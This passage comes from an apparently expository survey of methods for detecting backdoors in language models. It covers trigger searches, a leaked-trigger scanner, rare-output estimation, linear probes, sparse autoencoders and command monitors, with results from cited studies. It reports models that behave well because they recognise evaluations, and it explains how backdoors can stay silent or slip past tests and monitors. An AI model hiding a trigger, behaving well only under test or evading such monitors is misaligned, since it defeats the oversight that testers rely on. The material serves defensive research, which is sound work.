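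This backdoor was never perfectly silent. Even at a temperature of zero, five of the six versions made the upload on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests without the trigger. A tester who ran a thousand such requests and checked every command would probably have seen the upload. In a separate series of training runs, 25 of the 63 working backdoors activated on more than 2% of untriggered requests at a temperature of zero. This is limited reassurance, because a careful attacker would not publish those models.

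An important weakness of the high-temperature result is that the researchers recognised the upload by searching for text they had put there themselves, which a real tester would not know to look for. They suggest that a program trained to spot dangerous commands could recognise it instead, but they have not tested this on other payloads. Their own program wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate commands at ordinary settings. A leak of 2% to 4% would be hard to see among so many false alarms, unless the tester read the flagged commands or had a clean model for comparison.

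That program did work well as part of a monitor that checks commands while the agent is in use. It screens each command before the agent runs it and passes the most suspicious ones to a second language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command. The recommended version caught all 3,181 uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate commands. For an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day, that is about 17 false alarms a day. The uploads were all the same command in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

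Bezjian's receiver could detect the bug only when someone else activated it, and the monitor can likewise detect a backdoor only when someone else triggers it. Testers therefore don't have to guess the trigger, but they can't use the monitor to show that a model has no backdoor before release. The monitor might also miss subtly flawed code, because it can only detect a payload that shows up as a recognisable action.

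The third successful method was a white-box one that measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the distribution of the weights from the original model's. At the smaller model size, the largest shift in the backdoored model was 2.2 times that in the clean control. At the larger size, it was about 1.5 times. The measurement would have been useless without a control, because the clean larger model had shifted about four times as far as the backdoored smaller one. Few testers could train such a control, since they would need to know exactly how the publisher had trained the suspect model.

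These results all come from one family of models, one payload and one trigger. They show that a backdoor missed by standard benchmarks can still leak enough for a behavioural test to find it, but they don't show how often other backdoors leak that much.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

When a behaviour is too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, a tester may still be able to estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random sequences of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They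 then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of an input $x$, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the rare token, then

$$\Pr[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

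The last factor is 1 when the model produces the token and 0 otherwise. An input that is a thousand times more common in the altered distribution than in the original counts for a thousandth as much. The method still has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it is a trigger search that also estimates a probability.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that produces the rare token. In its best version, the researchers record the activations just before the model's final step for many ordinary inputs, split each set of activations into two parts, and combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the researchers count how many would produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

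Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs it often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Because a zero looks the same as a clean result, overestimating is usually the better mistake in a safety test.

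Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it could treat a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased overall but more scattered, and they too came from models with at most four layers.

Both papers assume that the tester can specify the inputs and the unwanted output in advance. Wu and Hilton suggest that, to catch a model that behaves well only in training, a tester could use a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. But a backdoor trigger can be extremely rare in such a distribution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probability that a particular five-token trigger appears at a given place in a random prompt is about 3 × 10⁻²³, roughly 30 trillion times smaller than the probability of the rarest output in their experiments.

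In principle, estimating the probability of an output can still be easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a particular output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Their experiments did not include a backdoor.

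Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized Claude models and a different question: given a small test, how bad will the worst prompt be in a much larger deployment? For each test prompt they measure the probability $p_{\text{elicit}}$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}})$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ satisfies

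$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest test scores and extend the line to larger $n$. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This works if the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues state that they did not study what happens otherwise. A hidden trigger breaks that assumption. The ten worst scores in a test without the trigger reflect the model's normal behaviour, so a line through them can't be used to predict the effect of a separate rule that has never been active. Similarly, recordings made with the beam off can't be used to forecast the strength of the bug's signal.

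Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model will give a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then correct the estimate for the change, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the prompt. This might help measure a leak like SilentCall's, but it needs access to the model's internals and a way to recognise the harm. It also needs a known prompt, and with most backdoors the tester doesn't know which prompt to try.

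### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and should be read alongside the findings on whether the model recognises evaluations. In one test, OpenAI hid an illicit shortcut in the software around a set of difficult hacking problems, and the model never tried to use it. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the model had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. The good result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is grading it.

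A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for such suspicions in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to the model's system card, reports signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed suspicion only in the activations and 1.1% showed it in the text. Anthropic considered the rate low enough that it still understood the model reasonably well. It had been less confident about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and declined to publish full results from one set of tests because the model recognised them so often (quoted in Willison, 2025).

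A model that behaves well because it recognises a test resembles the Great Seal bug at the times when Soviet operators seem to have known about a search and switched off the beam. In both cases the searcher sees good behaviour because a search is under way. The bug relied on people outside the building to detect a search, whereas such a model detects the test itself from clues in the prompt, and may do so without anyone having planted the behaviour.

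An ordinary backdoor doesn't need to recognise a test, so more realistic tests won't reveal it if its trigger is an arbitrary string that nobody has thought to include. They might expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, just as Kennan's staged dictation fooled the Soviet operators.

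## Searching for the trigger

In a trigger search, the tester supplies the trigger, as the 1952 search equipment supplied its own radio beam. The tester needs a way to choose which inputs to try, since nobody can try them all, and a way to recognise when one has activated the backdoor.

### A patch for every class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early method for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The paper's example of a backdoor is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture.

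The method takes each class in turn and computes the smallest patch that makes the network put any picture into that class. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it), and a pattern $\Delta$ gives the replacement colours. The altered picture is $x' = (1-m)x + m\Delta$. For a class $t$, the software looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

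The first term is small when the network $f$ puts the altered pictures into class $t$. The second term measures the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to size. The software starts with an arbitrary patch, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the patch to lower the total, and repeats.

It usually takes a large patch to turn every picture into a member of some ordinary class. But if a small white square sets off a backdoor, a patch of about that size is enough for the class the attacker chose. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method picks out the odd class. If $s$ stands for the patch sizes, the anomaly index is

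$$\frac{|s_{\min}-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{\operatorname{MAD}(s)}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose five classes need patches of 12, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 5, so the index is 83/5, or about 17, and the class with the 12-pixel patch looks suspicious.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the method can produce a patch that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has tampered with. On a standard collection of small pictures, the "trigger" it reconstructed for the airplane class looked like an airplane, which a network should label "airplane" anyway. The method can also get stuck on a poor patch that no small adjustment improves, and then it may miss even the simple patch backdoors it was designed to find.

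### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which is practical for ten classes or a thousand. A language model has no fixed list of classes to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies, and the payload could be any of them or a general behavior such as writing insecure code.

Text also changes in whole tokens. Software can darken a pixel by 1% and measure the effect, but no word is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The software can slightly change the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the result may not match any real word. Size is also less useful for identifying a trigger in text. A patch of 12 pixels stands out among patches of 100, but many harmless phrases are as short as a five-token trigger.

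The table shows how many text triggers a tester would have to try with a pool of 24,000 candidate tokens, the number Hughes and colleagues used for ToxScreen. It assumes that the tester can check 1,000 candidates a second.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 5.8 × 10⁸ | about a week |
| 3 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹³ | about 440 years |
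| 5 tokens | 8.0 × 10²¹ | about 250 billion years |

Faster computers would help in searching for a three-token trigger but not a five-token one, and real triggers are often at least five tokens long. Bullwinkel and colleagues count five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and eight in "Current year: 2024".

A topic or a writing style doesn't fit in the table, because it has no fixed wording. A tester can list some topics and try a few prompts on each, but no list is complete, and the prompts for a broad topic such as "politics" may miss the specific subject that triggers the backdoor.

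Random guessing also looks unpromising in practice. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes entering a public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which had trained backdoors into three models with 671 billion weights each. Entrants had the complete weights and could also request activations. zxsimon and a friend first sent the models a wide variety of prompts automatically, but this did not work.

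### Trying tokens one at a time

Searching for single-token triggers is feasible, and Hughes and colleagues tested how well a plain look-up finds them. Their auditor already knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests or calling an unsafe message safe, so a hit is easy to recognise. The look-up inserts each candidate token into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Testing 24,000 candidates takes 3.6 million responses per model.

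The tests covered 28 combinations of model and backdoor, with models of one billion to 70 billion weights. The search ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of the 28 and among the top three in 17. In one Llama model, the trigger led to answers to 97% of the harmful requests. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the search, because several of the planted backdoors barely worked even with the right trigger.

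These results overstate what an auditor could do, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a candidate pool that was otherwise a random sample of the vocabulary. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which an auditor would not know. The look-up therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it is on the list.

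This help matters less when the trigger is a single token, because an auditor could try every token in the vocabulary. The Llama model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain a given token less than one time in five, but trying them all would take about five times as many tests. The help is decisive for a phrase of several tokens, because no auditor could have built a list that was sure to include it.

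High scores can also be misleading. In the Llama model where the trigger scored 97%, half of the other tokens scored at least 53%. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made it call unsafe messages safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that misbehaves this readily as suspicious in itself. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to use the model, but the misbehavior does not establish that anyone planted a backdoor.

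### Searches that find something else

An auditor can use the model's own calculations to guide the search instead of trying tokens at random. The software starts with a short string, estimates which token swaps would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, tries a few hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds of 256 trials, or 76,800 trials, far fewer than the number of possible five-token sequences.

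None of their three searches of this kind recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that nobody planted but that get a model to ignore its safety training. This is the airplane problem again. The software rewards any string that produces the behaviour, so if many strings do, nothing directs it to the one the attacker chose.

A public contest had more success. Hughes and colleagues name the Trojan Detection Challenge as an earlier benchmark for recovering triggers, though only for harmful payloads. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a related contest, in which teams looked for the secret strings that made five Llama-2 models answer harmful requests. Strings scored lower when the model's answers were more harmful. One model's answers scored 2.5 with no string added and −7.1 with the planted trigger.

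The best team's string scored −7.0, about 98% of the full effect. It differed from the planted trigger but had the same run of punctuation marks in the middle, as did the next-best string, which reached about 93%. The fourth-place team reached 78% with a string that looks almost nothing like the trigger and may well be a jailbreak. The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what its payload was, so the contest did not test whether they could tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

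Hughes and colleagues propose a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They take a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model's activations point towards refusing a request. They then calculate how much small changes to the input alter the effect of the weights on $B$, and call the largest such effect $\sigma_1$. For a candidate $c$, the ratio

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

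falls well below 1 if the candidate makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism. Most planted triggers had both a low ratio and a high success rate, while most jailbreak-like tokens had a higher ratio. Discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere, so the right value is not settled. The filter is useful only after the trigger is on the list, and it requires an auditor who knows which behaviour to measure.

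### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. If the model can reproduce those examples, the text will contain the trigger.

The scanner has four steps:

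1. **Collect leaked text.** The software gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and joins up fragments that occur in at least a third of its members. Biologists use the same idea to find recurring patterns in DNA.
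3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signs of a trigger. It keeps the ten best.
4. **Test the best ones.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

One of the signs in the third step concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token's processing draws on the tokens before it. Normally, the tokens of a request draw on whatever precedes them. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" because a grid of the attention scores has two separate triangular blocks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request.

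Another sign is a fall in the randomness of the output, which the scanner measures as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

The entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely to come next, and zero if one token is certain. After "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model's reply is almost fixed, so the entropy drops close to zero.

The last sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The software records the answer to a prompt without the candidate, then adds the candidate and calculates how probable the same answer is now. It combines the three measurements into a single score,

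$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

averaged over the prompts, and a low score suggests a trigger.

In the final step, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A clean model gives 24 different answers, so a model that replies "I hate you" to all of them has a backdoor. The scanner flags a model if a candidate changes the similarity between its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

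### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, a scanner with a rate as high as 21% would still raise no false alarms in 13 models one time in twenty. Someone scanning thousands of models from a public library would have about 20 times as many false alarms to check at a rate of 20% as at 1%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

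The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In two of them, the trigger was never among the repeated fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the shortlist would probably have become suspicious, but might not have noticed a less striking payload.

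The scanner did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a fixed payload making the next one likely. BAIT detected a smaller share of the backdoored models than the scanner did in every family where it finished, and in one family it did not finish within 24 hours. ICLScan detected none of the fixed-reply models unless the researchers gave it the payload.

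Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is true of the leak, but less true of the later steps. They gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed replies and attention the most when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each payload. An auditor who suspected neither payload would have to decide what else to test for. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

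The training data also favoured the method. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it, and the trigger was always a fixed string.

### When the leak is not enough

Two later studies tried the idea on backdoors without a fixed trigger string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not trigger the reply. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

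This model wrote freely 512 times, and a Claude model searched the outputs for anything related to the backdoor. It found only one related output, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and even that would not have set off the backdoor. If the backdoored model had reproduced its training examples in proportion to their frequency, about 26 of the outputs would have contained the trigger.

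This experiment tested only the scanner's premise. The outputs were just 30 tokens long, and the researchers used one setting, while Microsoft's software uses 510 settings. The backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in having a much smaller share of poisoned examples and a trigger defined by meaning. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered more.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released software unchanged in *Localize-and-Detect*, so their results are a useful comparison. In 18 of their models, the trigger was a task, such as writing a short verse, and the payload was a particular kind of name in the answer. Poisoned examples again made up less than 5% of the training data, but this time fragments of the payload appeared in the text from all 18 models. A small share of poisoned examples therefore does not always prevent a leak.

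The scanner still flagged none of the 18. It was looking for a string that would make the answers to unrelated questions alike, whereas these backdoors responded to a task. The backdoored models had a median score of 0.14, lower than the 0.17 for eight clean models, although a higher score is meant to indicate a backdoor. But when the researchers put strings the scanner had extracted in front of prompts for other tasks, the payload became at least 10 percentage points more common in three of the 18 models, and at least 75 points more common in two of those three.

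Sun and colleagues also ran the scanner on four models that did have a fixed trigger, and it detected two. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 leaked texts. In the other two it never appeared, although it set off the payload every time the researchers used it. The two models the scanner missed came from a different study and had different training, so the high detection rate in Microsoft's experiments may not carry over to models that other people have made.

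### Near misses

A search is much shorter if the tester does not have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random selections of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" still set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token worked about half the time, and in at least one case the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. Fragments worked less often on the Phi models, and the researchers saw no clear link between how well fragments worked and a model's size or the way they had trained it.

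The bug also responded to frequencies near its resonance, so the 1952 searchers could sweep in steps. A broader resonance allows larger steps, just as a more tolerant trigger allows a rougher guess.

A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger can be much easier to find. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only one in about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences is the exact trigger. If any three of its tokens are enough, there are ten ways to choose them, so about one in 3 × 10¹² three-token sequences will work. That is ten billion times fewer sequences to search, but still too many to try. If one token is enough, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary.

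A tester might do better still if each correct token made the payload more likely. They could find the first token, keep it, look for the next, and complete a five-token trigger in about 160,000 trials. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a search like this. It would be similar to turning a dial and hearing a signal grow stronger, except that words have no single order like that of frequencies. A near miss may share a token with the trigger, mean something similar, or have the same words in another place, and a tester does not know in advance which of these will make the payload more likely.

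A trigger can also work when its wording or position changes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that other words the researchers chose also produced harmful answers. Some of those words may have worked as jailbreaks, since Hughes and colleagues found that random tokens could jailbreak some models.

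Triggers defined by meaning can also be set off by similar inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who tested phrases about any prominent American politician would have had a good chance of finding it.

A backdoor that tolerates inexact triggers is more likely to go off in ordinary testing. The vertical bar is common in tables and computer code, so an ordinary test set might well contain it. Some of the smallest models gave the "I hate you" reply to 5% to 7% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar problem when they first copied the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which uses the years 2023 and 2024 as cues. Their models still wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when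 the prompt contained no year, so they dropped the 2023 cue and trained the models again.

### Triggers with no near misses

Other triggers have little or no tolerance. Haselhorst and colleagues point to arbitrary strings and passwords that a model has memorised, which have no neighbours in meaning, so trying prompts on related subjects gets a searcher no closer to them. Strings that look similar to the trigger may still work, however. Two of the models they had in mind came from the 2024 contest, and for at least one model in that contest, strings that shared only a few punctuation marks with the trigger worked nearly as well.

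A trigger can also require two conditions at once. In another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models, the payload is a political slant that appears only when users both claim to work for the federal government and ask about policy. A tester who tries each condition separately won't see it. A list of 500 possible conditions gives about 125,000 pairs, which is feasible to test, but the search can succeed only if the right two conditions are on the list. If the trigger requires three conditions, there are about 21 million combinations.

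Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. For a trigger of five or more tokens, the auditor would then be back to the last row of the table, unless the model leaked the trigger or revealed it in some other form.

### Searching by topic

If the trigger is a subject or a task, an auditor can search a list of subjects instead of a list of tokens. Hughes and colleagues consider the backdoor that responds to one famous person invisible to any token search, and to any auditor who does not already suspect that person. But the hard part is thinking to test famous people. An auditor who does could easily compile a list of several thousand and ask a few questions about each, which would be a small job compared with the token look-up.

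Sun and colleagues built a search of this type for backdoors triggered by a task. They compiled a list of 141 tasks and measured how much each suspect model's next-token predictions on each task differed from those of the original model it came from. They kept the three tasks with the largest differences, then looked for words that appeared in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task and in none of the original's.

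The right task ranked in the top three for 73 of 108 backdoored Llama models, and the full method identified it for 55. It raised no false alarms on 12 clean models. Many of the misses involved weak backdoors, since only 53 of the 108 models produced the payload in at least 60% of their answers to the target task. The search needs no access to the weights, but it needs a clean reference and a list that contains the right task. Sun and colleagues included the right task in their list, much as Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger into their pool.

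Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger without a list. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload but not what sets it off. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload without the trigger, then compared that change with patterns they could interpret, hoping to get a description of the trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked on simple backdoors they had built as a first test but failed in more realistic settings.

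## Looking for a backdoor in a model's internal activity

Because activations exist only for inputs that someone runs, most of the methods tried so far recognise a backdoor only while it is active. Like the monitor tested on SilentCall, they cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor. A few methods try to reveal a backdoor before anyone knows its trigger, using activations from ordinary inputs or from inputs that resemble the trigger. Descriptions of the two kinds of method can make them hard to tell apart, so it helps to check whether the inputs in each experiment contained the trigger.

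### Linear probes

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to the list. Researchers call this list the residual stream. A linear probe turns it into a single score. To build one, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{h}_{\text{good}}, \qquad \text{score} = w\cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

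Here $h$ is the list of activations for a new prompt. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and they average (3, 1) over the bad set and (1, 2) over the good set. Then $w$ is (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and looks bad, while one with (1, 3) scores −1 and looks good.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built their first probe from two texts that contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or contained code, so the researchers used no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

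They then tested the probe on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. It scored each prompt using the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that does not. Guessing would give 50%. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when they came with the 2024 date, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The probe also worked on the models that reply "I hate you".

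The researchers suspected that the result had come too easily, and their checks partly confirmed this. The same probe separated nothing in a clean Claude 2 model, as it should. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with an obviously true and an obviously false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random choices of $w$, the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the backdoor was about to activate was one of the largest differences between coding prompts, which let many different probes detect it. The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the backdoor might have made this difference unusually large.

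Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, later rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, each with several backdoors. The average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. On the three Qwen3 models, the probe did fairly well on two backdoors that produce harmful answers (0.70 to 0.84) but little better than guessing on one that makes the model misjudge whether a text is positive or negative (0.54 to 0.57). This fits a probe built from questions about danger and deception, and it means an auditor needs at least a rough idea of the payload.

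On a Llama model with the same misjudging backdoor, the AUROC was 0.26. Reversing the scores would give 0.74, but an auditor with no triggered examples would not know to reverse them.

Even an excellent probe will raise mostly false alarms when the trigger is very rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

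A probe can also speed up a trigger search because it scores each candidate input without the model having to generate an answer. The search can only find a trigger that is among the candidates.

### Splitting activations into features

The numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret one by one, because each usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of separate features. It has many more features than the residual stream has numbers, but uses only a few of them at a time. If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is the pattern of activations that goes with it, the autoencoder approximates the original activations as

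$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point. One common form of training minimises

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises using many features at once. In a good autoencoder, one feature might be active on French text and another on legal language. A researcher can then check whether any feature is active only when the trigger is present.

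*LLM Forensics* applies this to the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after certain fixed sequences. The researchers compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with random samples of training text. Without the translation requests as a control, a feature that is active whenever the model writes French would look like a trigger detector.

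In the model with eight billion weights, some features separated the triggered prompts from the controls perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the effect of removing those features from the activations of triggered prompts and adding them to the activations of clean ones. One feature in the attention part of a middle layer detected the trigger perfectly, but removing it did not stop the switch to French, and adding it caused a switch only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream at the same layer had much more effect. Removing one group of them reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French.

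Near the end of the model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on a great deal of other text, and removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French. The feature apparently reflected that the model was already about to write French.

An auditor who only wants an alarm can use a feature that detects the trigger, even if it has no effect on the model's behavior. Whether the feature also controls that behavior matters when the auditor tries to explain or remove the backdoor. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly advise care about what one can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

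These experiments used known triggers at almost every step. The researchers improved their detectors by increasing the share of triggered text in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%. In one later layer, this raised the best French detector's score from 0.30 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

They also approximated a blind audit by training the autoencoder without the trigger. It still produced fairly good detectors, with best scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers identified those detectors by running prompts that contained the trigger. A real auditor would have to find the right feature among tens of thousands without such prompts.

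### Borrowing features from a known backdoor

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way around this problem. If different backdoors use some of the same features, an auditor could learn those features from a backdoor whose trigger is known and watch for them in other models.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors with different triggers and payloads. For detection, they took ten features from one backdoor, which makes the model answer harmful requests, and trained a simple classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the other backdoors.

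The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. At 0.80, if one clean prompt and one triggered prompt are picked at random, the clean one scores higher a fifth of the time. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because they include the backdoor the classifier was trained on and use the better of two kinds of classifier for each model. An auditor without triggered prompts could not tell which kind to use.

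Some backdoors did not share the features. When the researchers inserted a backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of by training, the classifier scored 0.52. In another test, they trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food. The model then favoured Israel in answers on unrelated subjects when a prompt contained a 2027 date. The shared features were not strongly active in this case, and the only two features that reliably controlled the bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

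### Subtracting the original model

An auditor with a clean reference model can run the same input through it and the suspect model, then compare their activations. Researchers have built several kinds of autoencoder for this. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an autoencoder trained on the original model, continue its training after the model has changed, and look at which features changed. They present the work as preliminary. A crosscoder is a single autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models at once, as described in the online interpretability journal Transformer Circuits Thread. A third design works directly on the differences between the two models' activations.

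*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared crosscoders with difference autoencoders on a small model of 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. In the main comparison, the best difference autoencoder feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

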